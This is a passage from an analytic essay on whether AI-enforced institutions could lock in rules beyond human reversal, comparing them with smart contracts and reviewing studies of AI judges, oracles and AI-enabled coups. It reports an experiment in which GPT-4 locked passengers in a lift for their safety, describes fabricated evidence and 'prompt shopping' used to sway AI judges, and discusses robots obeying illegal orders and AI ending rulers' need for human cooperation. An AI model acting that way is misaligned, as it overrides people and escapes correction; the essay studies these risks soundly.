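A smart contract also has no information about agreements that people make elsewhere, so they can undo its results without a fork, vote or emergency power. Suppose a contract moves 100 ether from a farmer to a trader because of a faulty price report. The trader can send the money back, or the two can deduct it from the price of their next deal. Either remedy cancels the effect of the transfer, even though the code ran exactly as written.

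Third parties can do the same for theft victims. After the Wormhole theft, the trading firm Jump Crypto, a backer of the project, replaced all the stolen ether with its own, so nobody had to reverse a transaction.

People can evade a rule this way as well as soften it. If a contract forbids the owner of a token to transfer it, the owner can sell the secret key that controls it. The ledger shows the same address holding the same token as before. (The buyer has to trust the seller not to keep a copy of the key, so this isn't a perfect substitute for a sale.)

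Ordinary contracts depend on much of this informal adjustment. Levy's *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart* describes how people deliberately leave terms vague, include terms that no court would uphold, and choose not to enforce terms that a court would. They use contracts to manage a relationship, and Levy objects that smart contracts neglect this. The parties can partly make up for it by settling afterwards. A lender who would have overlooked a late payment can still refund the penalty, but by then the contract may have sold the borrower's collateral.

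Settlement, however, works only if the person who gained from the code agrees to it, a court can force them, or somebody else is willing to pay. The DAO's attacker was anonymous and nobody had 3.6 million ether to give away, so the investors needed a fork.

### What an AI enforcer could observe

An AI-enforced institution could draw on cameras, financial records and private communications, and it could send robots or people to check anything that remained unclear. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026), an article on how highly capable AI might change legal systems, gives modest early examples. AI agents could search government payments for fraud, look for tax evasion, or watch street cameras and issue traffic citations.

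Such an enforcer would probably notice the trader's refund, but it would have no reason to object if its rules required only the first payment. To prevent such workarounds, the founders would have to forbid private arrangements that undo an outcome, as they might well do in a treaty. If two governments both grew tired of inspecting each other, they could satisfy a smart contract by each reporting a successful inspection every year, but an AI with its own inspectors would find out that nobody had visited the sites.

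Perception would help the enforcer detect breaches, preparation for a breach, and changes in circumstances. Not all of these abilities make an arrangement harder to escape.

Detecting breaches closes any escape route that depends on nobody finding out, such as the sale of a key or the false inspection reports.

Detecting preparation probably matters more for lock-in than detecting finished acts. The DAO fork followed a month of public argument, and even the Cronos validators had to talk to one another before they could rewind their chain. Opponents of an AI-enforced order would need time to gather allies and equipment, and an enforcer that read their messages could find them long before they were ready. But preparation is also harder to identify. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10 million are planning a revolt, and a detector catches 99% of plotters while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone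 else. It would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. A ruthless enforcer could act against all of them, but one whose constitution protects the innocent would have to investigate further, which would give the plotters more time.

Noticing changed circumstances could instead justify relief. Courts sometimes release people from a contract when an unforeseen event has made it impossible to perform. A smart contract can't release them unless its programmers foresaw the event and arranged for an oracle to report it. An AI enforcer might notice by itself that, say, a banned chemical had become the only treatment for a new disease.

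Whether anyone gets relief would still depend on the rules. Verifact Markets, a company that launched in autumn 2026, takes bets on disputed facts about the past, such as whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. It settles a bet once its system is more than 90% confident of the answer. The result is then final, and later evidence does not reopen it (Randall 2026, *Prediction markets get a new twist*). If Verifact learned that it had been wrong, its terms would still give the losers nothing. An AI enforcer with excellent perception could likewise spend centuries detecting errors that its rules give it no way to remedy.

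### Perfect enforcement and legal reform

Kolt warns that superhuman detection could allow what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain called perfect enforcement, in which the authorities discover and punish even the smallest violation. Today they miss most violations. The economists Gary Becker (1968) and George Stigler (1970) argued that a society stops well short of punishing everybody because catching and convicting offenders is expensive. If AI made detection cheap, much of that reason would disappear.

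Imperfect enforcement lets people try out a forbidden way of living, though legislators may not have intended this. In the United States, tens of millions of people had used cannabis illegally before voters in Colorado and Washington legalised it in 2012. Voters could judge from their own or their neighbours' experience whether using it deserved a prison sentence. If the police had caught every user from the start, far fewer people would have had that experience. Kolt makes a similar argument about civil disobedience, which perfect enforcement could make impossible. People who want to challenge a law might face punishment before they can put their case to a court.

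De Filippi and Hassan (2018), in *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology*, make the related point that people can break a law and face the consequences later, whereas code can prevent the breach. Their example is copy protection on music and films, which often blocks copying that copyright law allows, such as for parody or teaching. Skilled users have usually found workarounds, but an AI enforcer that could detect and stop those workarounds would remove that option.

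A good reply is that imperfect enforcement is often unfair. When the police can catch only some offenders, prejudice can influence whom they pursue. Rare punishments also tend to be harsh. On Becker's account, a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine costs an offender as much on average as a certain fine of $100, so an enforcer that caught everyone could be more lenient. Accurate fact-finding would also spare people who had done nothing wrong. Kolt himself expects AI to both strengthen and weaken institutions based on the rule of law.

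Strict enforcement may even speed up reform. Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew no way of getting bad laws repealed as effective as enforcing them strictly. People who had ignored a law because it never affected them would begin to feel it.

Grant's argument assumes that somebody has the power to repeal the law. Under a constitution that nobody may amend, strict enforcement would only make people more unhappy with it. The reply about fairness doesn't settle the matter either, because an enforcer can apply a terrible rule to everyone accurately and evenly. But the worry about reform is about punishment, and an enforcer that detects every breach doesn't have to punish every one. The founders could tell the enforcer to leave minor breaches alone, or to suspend a penalty while someone contests the rule. If they didn't, better perception would make a bad rule harder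 to correct.

### How well AI finds facts

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI perceives accurately. People have begun to use AI to settle disputes and report facts, though under close supervision. In November 2025, the arbitration organisation AAA-ICDR (2025) made an AI arbitrator available for two-party construction cases argued entirely on documents. It had not issued its first award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The AI summarises the submissions and drafts an award for a person to review (Gorer, *AI Arbitration*, 2026). It can perceive a building site only through what the two parties choose to submit.

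Kota tested AI as an oracle on 1,189 questions from the betting exchange Kalshi whose outcomes were already known. Three models received the same search results, and a vote weighted by their confidence was right 83.43% of the time, compared with 82.42% for the best single model. When the models debated first, accuracy fell to about 76%, because some models switched from right answers to wrong ones that others had stated confidently. On the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.87% of the time.

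The small gain from voting matters for the lock-in recipe, which uses redundant copies to correct errors. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right about 90% of the time. Kota's models fell well short of that because they tended to fail on the same questions. Copies of a single AGI would presumably share even more of their mistakes. Voting among them protects against a faulty chip, but much less against a forged document they all read.

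Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, studied harder cases, 259 Polymarket outcomes that users had formally disputed. The best model agreed with the eventual vote of UMA's token holders in 89.58% of them. This is weaker evidence than agreement with the facts, because the voters may have been wrong, as some losing bettors thought. When the models predicted from a market's rules whether it would end in a dispute, the best was right only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from events in the world, which suggests that founders could not foresee most arguments about facts, however carefully they drafted the rules.

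AI does worse when somebody sets out to deceive it. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to rate false claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The models mostly rejected the claims when shown no evidence for them, but carefully fabricated evidence raised their ratings by 93% on average. GPT-5's average rating for the subtlest claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91. Human experts found 89.5% of the fabricated material credible, so people might not have done much better.

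Repetition can also mislead a model. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested models on claims about invented people. A small model, phi4, accepted 21% of the false claims after one news report and 90% after three identical reprints. Copies swayed the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro less, and it accepted none of the false claims once the experimenters added a note that all the reports came from one source. But someone had to supply that note, and the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rate as false ones, because they had little besides the reports to judge by.

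These experiments used models well behind the best of late 2026, so the error rates have probably fallen, but greater capability alone may not fix the problem. In Wan and colleagues' tests, a model built for reasoning was more susceptible than standard ones. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment in which larger models appeared more likely to trust false legal sources that looked authoritative. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that AI judges often gave a one-sided verdict on conflicting evidence even after listing the opposing items themselves, so they had the evidence but failed to weigh it.

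### A difference of degree

No enforcer has direct access to the truth. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a book on blockchain alternatives to the nation state, compares oracles to sense organs and notes that humans have a version of the oracle problem too. Caldarelli similarly concludes that AI can filter and compare reports but still depends on inputs that somebody supplies. In that respect, a smart contract and an AI enforcer differ only in degree.

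*When prediction markets fail* (a16zcrypto) describes a proposal that falls between blockchain code and enforcement by advanced AI. An AI model would settle bets, with the exact model and instructions recorded on the blockchain when the contract begins. Such a contract could use far more information than a single thermometer reading. But the model's weaknesses would be locked in too, and a cheat with access to the same model could test a forgery on it beforehand.

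The difference in degree could still be very large. A contract that depends on one airport sensor cannot check the reading against another source. An AI enforcer could compare nearby weather stations, check the cameras and send someone to look, so a cheat would have to falsify all of that evidence consistently. Faking one document might remain feasible for a long time, but hiding an army from such an enforcer for years would be much harder, and overthrowing a dominant institution would probably require something closer to hiding an army.

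Forgery would be most useful where the rules allow relief. If the enforcer may suspend a rule when circumstances change, people who want to escape the rule need only convince the enforcer that circumstances have changed. A smart contract with no such clause cannot be escaped this way, so in this one respect better perception could make an AI-enforced order easier to escape than code.

An enforcer also gains little from perceiving something it cannot act on. Ethereum's software had no access to the messages in which people planned the DAO fork, but access would not have prevented the fork, because the miners could still have replaced the software.

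## Literal execution and interpretation by purpose

An enforcer that has all the facts still needs to work out what a rule requires. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park. An automatic barrier that closes in front of anything heavier than 300 kilograms *executes* an engineer's version of the ban. A warden who considers whether an ambulance counts as a vehicle *interprets* the ban, and a council that votes to let ambulances in *amends* it. A blockchain only executes rules, so people have to interpret and amend them. An AI-enforced institution would execute and interpret its rules, and its founders would decide whether anyone could amend them.

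The argument from precedent depends partly on the enforcer executing rules literally. People used a fork to undo The DAO's loss because its code had done something that almost none of its investors wanted. An AI that understood what they wanted might have prevented the loss and made the fork unnecessary. It is less clear whether this would be good for the people living under such an enforcer.

### Why rules leave gaps

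The park example comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who used it in 1958. A lorry is clearly a vehicle and a pedestrian clearly isn't, but a bicycle or an electric toy car is doubtful. Hart thought that general words always have both clear and doubtful cases, which he called open texture. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he gave two reasons why careful drafting can't remove the doubtful cases. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and their aim is unsettled for the combinations they haven't considered. A council that wanted a quiet park may never have weighed quiet against a child's enjoyment of a toy car. Asking the councillors what they had meant wouldn't help, because they would have to make a new choice.

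Contracts have gaps for similar reasons. Rodrigues points out that negotiating over every contingency would cost too much, and that people couldn't think of them all. Under ordinary law, when something unforeseen happens or the parties disagree about a term, a court decides which rule fills the gap. A program on a blockchain always does something with the inputs it receives, even in a situation its authors never imagined, so there is no "legal intervention point", Rodrigues's term for the point at which a court could step in and supply the missing rule. Writing an agreement in code therefore leaves it just as incomplete, but the program's accidental behaviour fills the gaps.

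### What gives code its meaning

Grimmelmann (2019) argues in *All smart contracts are ambiguous* that supporters of smart contracts, who often reply that code at least has a definite meaning, are only partly right. He begins with a well-known American case in which the meaning of "chicken" depended on how people used the word. The buyer had ordered 100,000 pounds of chicken and expected young birds suitable for frying, while the seller thought any chicken would do. The court found evidence for both readings, and the buyer lost for lack of proof.

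Grimmelmann then shows that a program's meaning also depends on people, though less directly. In version 2.7 of the programming language Python, the expression 3/2 gives 1, because the slash stands for division without a remainder, while in version 3.7 it gives 1.5. The expression itself doesn't determine which version applies. Programmers agree on that, and they can change their agreement later. Blockchains depend on agreement in the same way. A 32-megabyte block is valid on Bitcoin Cash but invalid on Bitcoin, two networks with a shared history that split over block size. The DAO's terms pointed to code on "the Ethereum blockchain", and after the fork two chains could fit that description. Grimmelmann concludes that "there is no escape from politics, because blockchains are made out of people."

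This is a good argument against the idea that code can be independent of human agreement, but it doesn't show that The DAO's withdrawal function was ambiguous on the day of the attack. Every node ran the function and got the same result, and the dispute was about whether to keep accepting it. Grimmelmann grants that a program is usually far more definite than a written contract once people have agreed on the language. He says the meanings of natural languages change a little all the time, while blockchain languages hardly change until their users alter them abruptly, in what he calls "occasional earthquakes".

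The withdrawal function had a different defect. It was meant to let a dissatisfied member leave with their own share, but the code didn't state that purpose. The purpose existed only in the project's descriptions and investors' expectations, so the nodes had nothing to check the result against.

### How an AI judge might work

An AI enforcer could make that comparison. *AGI and Lock-in*, from Forethought, describes a design that stores the institution's goal as one or more minds. These could be emulations of the human founders, but are more likely to be AIs trained to understand the founders' rules. Other AI systems do the everyday work and refer unclear cases to the stored minds, which act as a central judge so that different parts of the institution don't come to interpret the goal differently.

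For each hard case, the institution starts a new copy of the AI judge from storage. The copy has learned nothing since the founding, and the institution tells it only what it needs to know for the case. This limits the chance that its values have shifted, but the ruling could still depend on how the case is summarised, and the order of the arguments may matter too. The institution therefore starts several copies and gives each a different summary. The copies compare and discuss their conclusions, and they can suggest how to brief further copies.

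Suppose a constitution bans certain weapons, and somebody invents a medical device that could be turned into one. The institution asks ten copies of its AI whether to allow the device, telling five about the patients first and five about the danger first. If all ten would allow it, the answer probably doesn't depend on the order of the briefing. If they split according to what they were told first, the rules don't clearly settle the matter.

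Finnveden and colleagues expect that people could usually find the cause of such a discrepancy and correct the AI's design. If they couldn't, a cautious institution could choose an option that is certainly not catastrophic, even if it isn't the best one, and in this example it might ban the device. It could also build simple AI systems to recognise whatever argument had caused the discrepancy and keep it away from the judge. An institution that was very averse to change could halt philosophy, or even technological progress, so that fewer new dilemmas arose.

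### The DAO withdrawal under three enforcers

Under The DAO's original code, a member could turn 100 ether into 2,000 by calling the withdrawal function 20 times, and all 20 transfers would go through. The other investors objected, but the code had no way to receive objections, so they had to persuade the people who ran the software.

What an AI that follows the text would do depends on which text it is given. The DAO's terms gave the code priority over every other document. An AI that followed those terms would pay out the full 2,000 ether, even though it understood that hardly any investor wanted this. Greater intelligence wouldn't change the result, because the terms themselves require literal execution. If the founders had instead written in plain English that "a member may leave with their share", the AI would stop after paying the first 100 ether, because that was the attacker's whole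 share. The attacker's only complaint would be that the published program seemed to permit more. But the English rule would also be unclear in some cases, such as whether a "share" includes rewards from projects that haven't yet paid out.

An AI instructed to serve the depositors' purpose would have allowed the first transfer and refused the other 19. It could also have told the attacker apart from the Robin Hood Group, although the group would have had little to rescue. The attacker would have objected, and so might members who had joined because they wanted a fund in which nobody had discretion. Some of those members presumably moved to Ethereum Classic.

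Serving a purpose is harder when the depositors disagree. If members with 40% of the money all tried to leave after an unpopular vote, the code would let them go. The fund exists to invest, though, and losing that much might ruin the projects it has already promised to support. But the withdrawal right was meant to protect people who had lost a vote. The more than 11,000 investors had no single view on this, and many probably had no view at all, as Hart's toy car example suggests. The AI would have to choose for them. Members who disliked its choice would find it hard to prove a mistake, because they would have no exact wording to hold it to.

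Broad aims can also justify a lot of interference. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift and told it to obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. A passenger mentioned a lockdown over a deadly virus. When a couple then asked to go down to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later let them out on the grounds that keeping them there would now do more harm than good.

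### Experiments with AI judges

Instructing an AI to follow a text or serve a purpose would be easy, but recent evidence on how reliably models would do either is mixed.

Models seem able to tell the letter of a rule from its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment in which a flat's owner bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes violates the letter of the rule but not its purpose, and a barefoot visitor with filthy feet does the opposite. People consider both letter and purpose when they judge such cases, and earlier work found that language models' judgments closely tracked theirs.

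The most careful comparison of AI with professional judges is Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026). They used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges, and later 91 law students, decided an appeal by a general convicted of aiding war crimes. Half the participants saw an earlier ruling that supported the conviction, and half saw one that supported reversing it. The defendant was described either as regretting the war and working for reconciliation or as mocking the court, a difference that should have been legally irrelevant. They ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations of ruling and defendant.

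When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the human judges did so only 40% of the time. Overall, the defendant's character had no significant effect on the model or the students, but it did affect the judges, although none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Posner and Saran call the model a formalist, meaning that it sticks to legal materials. The label fits only loosely, because a precedent for reversal lowered the model's rate of upholding convictions only from 98% to about 76%. The human sample was also small, with about eight judges for each combination of precedent and defendant.

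In a follow-up test that is more relevant to an AI meant to be flexible, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges take sympathy into account and that it should too. The model often mentioned the defendant's good deeds and then dismissed them as irrelevant. The instruction did change its behaviour, but not as intended, because precedent no longer had an effect. Founders who told an AI to be merciful might likewise get a different change in its behaviour, so they would need to test how it responds.

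Another experiment was more favourable to AI. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, describes a test in which human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and made none.

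Consistency is much lower when the meaning of the words is in doubt. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 short insurance disputes, such as whether a satnav that happened to be in a car was a "car accessory". It put each question in nine ways, for instance by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes", or by asking whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered. All nine wordings produced the same verdict in only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute. This somewhat exaggerates the problem, because many of the models were small and a question like "do you disagree that John is not covered?" would confuse people too. GPT-4 was the most consistent, giving the same verdict on at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes. Its answers to the plain yes-or-no question could predict the majority view of human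 respondents 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered".

Different models also read the same rule differently. He and colleagues took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models and had five other models judge whether real chatbot replies complied. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the principle that a reply should show a desire only for humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85% of them. Telling all the models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading the words narrowly or broadly, generally reduced disagreement over the five most disputed principles, though some methods worked much better than others.

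Newer models have probably become steadier, but Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes differences between models that greater ability might not remove. Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, studied 158,388 decisions by five AI systems. Each system had to advise whether to break a contract when a better offer came along and the other side could be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Both correctly calculated how good an offer had to be to make a breach profitable. The difference apparently lay in whether they treated a promise as worth keeping for its own sake, which philosophers and lawyers also dispute.

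These results matter for anyone founding an AI-enforced institution, because founders who believed they were fixing the meaning of a text would also be fixing one model's way of reading it. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) add in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that private interests shape the models. The founders could examine a model at length before relying on it, but they couldn't test it on disputes nobody had thought of yet. Comparing copies that had been briefed differently would show whether a ruling depended on wording, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that every copy shared.

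### Whether people would still need a way out

An enforcer that understands the purposes of rules would plausibly be more humane than code, so people would have less need to escape it. Many complaints about rigid rules arise because literal enforcement produces results the rule's author never intended. The DAO's investors had this kind of complaint, and an AI that served their purpose would have spared them a month of crisis and a divided community.

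The benefit of interpreting a rule by its purpose depends on the purpose, though. An enforcer that lets in the new shoes because the floor will stay clean will also close the loophole for the barefoot visitor with filthy feet. That seems fair in a flat, but it is more worrying if the rule is a bad one. During Prohibition in the United States, companies legally sold bricks of concentrated grape juice with a warning not to leave the dissolved juice in a cupboard for 20 days, because it would turn into wine. An enforcer serving the ban's purpose would have seized the bricks. Similarly, a constitution that required reverence for one religion might not forbid private meetings of another. A literal enforcer would leave those meetings alone, whereas one that served the founders' purpose might break them up.

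This supports the opposite conclusion, that interpretation would remove both the reason and the means to reopen a bad rule. The DAO partly supports the claim about means. The Robin Hood Group could act without the operators' help only because the code treated rescuers and thieves alike. The rescuers happened to share the fund's purpose, so an enforcer that interpreted the rules by that purpose would have made their work unnecessary. But people who opposed the purpose of an AI-enforced order would lose this method.

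The part about reasons is weaker. The bug in The DAO harmed thousands of people at once, and anyone could read the amount on a public ledger, which made it easy for the victims to organise. An AI judge that ruled on cases one at a time might leave the losing parties scattered, each with a separate explanation for their loss. But unpopular interpretations can also unite people. In 1793 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution allowed citizens of one state to sue another state in federal court. This alarmed the states so much that within two years they had ratified the Eleventh Amendment to overturn the decision. Much would depend on whether the AI's rulings were public and whether people could do anything about them, as the American states could.

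Interpretation may also open a new kind of loophole. Arguments can't change what a smart contract does, but an AI that considers arguments can misjudge them. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which an interested party rewords a question until the model gives the answer they want. This would probably work on many current systems, but it would be much less likely to work against an institution that wrote its own briefings, compared several of them and screened out arguments that had caused trouble before.

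### Flexible application and openness to change

An enforcer that interprets by purpose could vary its rulings with the circumstances while always serving the aim that the founders chose, much as a thermostat varies a boiler's output to keep a room at the same temperature. This flexibility would not bring people who wanted a different aim any closer to getting it.

Flexibility can even make a rule last longer. American drug laws used to rely on lists of banned substances, which chemists evaded by slightly altering the molecules. In 1986 Congress extended the ban to substances "substantially similar" to those on the most restricted lists. The new wording was vaguer and needed more interpretation, but it was much harder to evade. A weapons treaty enforced by a program with a fixed list would similarly lose its force as technology advanced, and the parties could escape it simply by waiting.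 An AI that understood the list's purpose could apply the treaty to weapons invented centuries later. Under the definition of lock-in, the future would be more locked in with the AI than with the program, even though the AI's individual rulings would be harder to predict.

Interpretation can change a rule in substance. In 1958 the US Supreme Court said that the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments takes its meaning from "evolving standards of decency", so a change in public morality can make a punishment unlawful without anyone amending the text. Founders could give an AI judge the same instruction. But the institution restarts the stored judge from its original state to keep later attitudes from affecting it. The judge would learn about those attitudes only as facts, and they would change its ruling only if the founders had told it to give them weight. However well an AI interprets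 rules, the system is open to change only if the AI is instructed to follow living people.

Doubtful cases show this most clearly. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) worry that models pick one meaning for a disputed word and present it as settled. One of their examples is an American insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". A judge consulted a language model, and models have answered both yes and no with equal confidence, depending on the prompt. Once people build on such an answer, it becomes hard to reopen. Human courts can avoid this by deciding a case on narrow grounds or declining to hear it until the public debate has matured.

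Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe a design for content moderation that preserves some of that openness. A model judges a post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who wrote the policy, because their wording may need revision. The lock-in design can also detect cases that a rule doesn't settle, by briefing copies of the judge differently and checking whether they disagree. But it doesn't then ask living people what the rule should be. If it can't resolve the disagreement, the institution may choose a safe option and avoid the question from then on.

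Posner wants people to keep such decisions even when a case is so close that the choice is almost arbitrary. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, he said that a person should "flip the coin", because others could then dispute the result. An AI-enforced institution could adopt this policy with little danger to its founders' main aims, since by definition the rules don't settle a close call. For the same reason, the policy would give people only limited control. The park's council could decide about bicycles and toy cars as those cases came up, but it would need the power to amend the rules to let in lorries.

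## Whose cooperation keeps the rules in force

If a barrier keeps lorries out of a park, somebody has to repair it and pay for its electricity, and somebody has to reset it if the council votes to let lorries in. A blockchain's operators do this kind of work, and nearly every successful reversal of a blockchain rule relied on them or on people who held special keys. An AI enforcer might do all of the work itself, which would take away what has been the most important way to reverse a rule on blockchains.

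### What keeps operators at work

A blockchain pays its miners or validators in its own tokens, so they would be working for nothing if users stopped accepting those tokens in exchange for goods or other money. People who run ordinary nodes are usually unpaid.

Bitcoin's miners receive new coins and fees for each block, but they can't spend the new coins until the chain has grown by another 100 blocks. A miner who builds on a block that everyone else ignores pays for the electricity and earns nothing. Ethereum has more leverage over its validators because it holds their deposits. Validators earn a small reward for voting on time and lose a little for missing votes. A validator who votes for two conflicting blocks loses part of the deposit and has to leave the network. The loss grows with the number of validators who commit the same offence at about the same time, so members of a large conspiracy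 can lose their entire deposits.

### A chain with 100 validators

Suppose a chain with Ethereum's rules has 100 validators, each with 32 ether on deposit. Making a block final then takes a two-thirds majority of 67 validators. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a page of the project's documentation, explains what groups of different sizes could do.

| Validators acting together | What they can do |
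|---|---|
| 33 or fewer | Very little, because the other 67 can still make blocks final |
| 34 to 50 | Stop blocks from becoming final for a while or, with unusual control over the timing of messages, make two conflicting chains final |
| 51 to 66 | Also decide which transactions enter the chain, and in what order |
| 67 or more | Also make blocks final without anyone else's votes, and replace blocks that were already final |

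The halt in the second row is temporary. If 34 validators stop voting, the remaining 66 fall just short of two-thirds, and new blocks keep appearing without becoming final. The protocol then drains the absent validators' deposits until they hold less than a third of the total. The 66 active validators have 2,112 ether between them, so the other 34 have to drop from 1,088 ether to below 1,056, a loss of slightly less than one ether each. If 50 validators stopped voting, each would lose about half of its deposit before the chain recovered.

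The 34 could do more damage by voting twice. If they showed one block to half of the other validators and a rival block to the other half, each block would get 34 + 33 = 67 votes, and both would become final. The 34 would lose their entire deposits, and everyone else would have to agree, outside the software, on which chain to keep.

Even all 100 validators couldn't create ether from nothing or spend it without the owner's key, because every node runs the transactions itself and rejects any that break its rules. To confiscate a thief's ether, 67 validators could install software that allowed this and finalise a chain that included the confiscation. But only people who had also installed the new software would accept that chain. An exchange that kept the old version would ignore the 67 validators' new blocks and follow whatever the other 33 produced.

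### How users can leave

Users can defeat a change to the rules by doing nothing, since their old software rejects it automatically. Censorship takes more effort to resist. If 67 validators left one person's payments out of every block, the blocks would break no rules, so everyone's software would accept them. To resist, users would need new software that ignored the censors' chain and removed the censors as validators.

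The Ethereum documentation also describes a milder penalty, in which users expel the censors but let them keep their deposits. Even that would give users time, because new validators have to join through a queue. Adding enough of them to double the total on deposit would take about 200 days.

Leaving would also harm people who had done nothing wrong. Exchanges might have paid out dollars for ether that the new chain no longer recognised, and anyone who had profited from the censors' chain, honestly or not, would have a reason to oppose the move. Because this defence depends on people agreeing, the documentation lists misinformation, intimidation of developers and bribery as attacks on the network. Many of these attacks need little money or technical skill.

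### More than one stable outcome

Biais, Bisière and colleagues (2018), in *The blockchain folk theorem*, used game theory to test the common assumption that self-interested miners would keep to a single chain without being told to. In their model, miners choose which block to build on, and the coins they earn are worth more when more miners work on the same chain. Coins from a chain with only one miner are worth nothing.

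Suppose nine of ten miners work on chain A. The tenth would earn worthless coins on chain B, so it works on A too. But if the other nine moved to B, the tenth would do best to follow. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that nobody can gain by switching alone. The miners might all move because of a public signal that has no bearing on the chain's merits, if each expects the others to switch when they see it.

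The model also allows a lasting split. Coins that a miner earned before the split exist on both chains, but later coins exist only on the chain where the miner earned them. Since miners have to wait before selling, those who have built up earnings on a small chain may want to keep it running. This incentive applies only to miners, or pools of miners, so large that their leaving would lower the coin's value. By January 2018, Ethereum Classic had survived for a year and a half with about 5% of Ethereum's computing power, and its coin was worth about 3.5% as much as Ethereum's.

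Biais and colleagues describe an accidental split in which miners worked out what to expect of each other. On 11 March 2013, Bitcoin miners using version 0.8 of the software added a block that version 0.7 rejected. Most of the computing power was on the 0.8 chain, so under Bitcoin's usual rule that chain should have won. But keeping it would have forced everyone still using 0.7 to upgrade. The operator of BTC Guild, a large mining pool, told the developers that he could restore the 0.7 chain's majority single-handedly and only needed confirmation that he should. He then switched the pool back to 0.7, giving up its earnings on the 0.8 chain. The miners took about eight hours to reunite and discarded more than 24 blocks. During the split, the price of a bitcoin fell from about $48 to $36.

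The model is about miners, who, unlike Ethereum's present validators, have no deposits to lose, so it doesn't apply directly to those validators. But it helps explain why the DAO fork could succeed without anyone defeating the old rules' supporters, because most operators only had to expect that most of the others would switch to the new rules.

### Why rulers need people

Soldiers and officials face a similar choice when a government gives an order they dislike. Refusing alone is dangerous, but if everyone refuses, the government has nobody left to punish them. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, and the army's commanders declined to fight them. Kapp gave up after four days in which ministry officials refused to follow his instructions, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike cut off much of the city's electricity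 and water.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could end rulers' dependence on other people's cooperation. Even a dictator currently needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can withhold their help. If AI and robots could do the same jobs, a leader might replace these people with personally loyal systems. Strikes would then have much less effect. The leader could also replace the allies who had helped to stage the coup, and might stay in power indefinitely.

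Davidson and colleagues don't expect AI to be loyal to leaders by default. They think people would press for military AI to obey the law, and that such systems would face close scrutiny. But they worry that this pressure might fail during a crisis. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody clearly settles which comes first. As a result, the robots would in some circumstances follow an illegal order that helped the head of state seize power.

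They recommend that developers train AI to refuse to assist coups, and that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers. These are good precautions against a usurper, but they wouldn't help people escape a constitution already in force. In Romania in December 1989, the army turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu's government within a week of firing on protesters. Robots that reliably defended the constitutional order would have refused to join that revolution, as they would a coup.

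*AGI and Lock-in*, also from Forethought, applies the argument to AI-enforced institutions. It distinguishes two kinds of rebellion. In the first, essential supporters such as the army start the rebellion or allow it. In the second, the rebellion succeeds even though they resist. If AI aligned with the institution's goal performed every critical function, the institution would have no human supporters to desert it, and the first kind would disappear. Whether the second kind can happen depends on how much stronger the enforcer is than its opponents.

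In the worked example, such an enforcer would be like a single participant that held all 100 deposits and didn't care what the tokens were worth. Users could still stop believing in its rules, but that wouldn't harm it.

### Guards, officials and electricians

The claim that no human supporters could desert depends on AI having taken over *every* critical function. AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose desertion usually brings a government down and still depend on people to make chips, supply electricity and repair machines.

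*GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the American think tank CSIS, gives one sign that AI still depends on workers. CSIS had earlier named chips, money and electric power as the main limits on building AI infrastructure in the United States. In July 2025 the government's AI Action Plan added skilled labour to these limits, including the people who build and wire data centres.

AI will probably replace officials before electricians, because most of an official's work is reading, writing and deciding. Soldiers may come in between, since a drone can be dangerous without the dexterity of human hands. So for some years a ruler could need no human soldiers or officials but still need people to keep the electricity running.

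Those people may not all be able to use their position, because their refusals would take effect at very different speeds. A walkout by power station workers might disrupt data centres within days, once the backup generators ran out of fuel. If chipmakers walked out, the chips already in use would keep working for years, and an enforcer with a good stockpile could spend that time training replacement workers.

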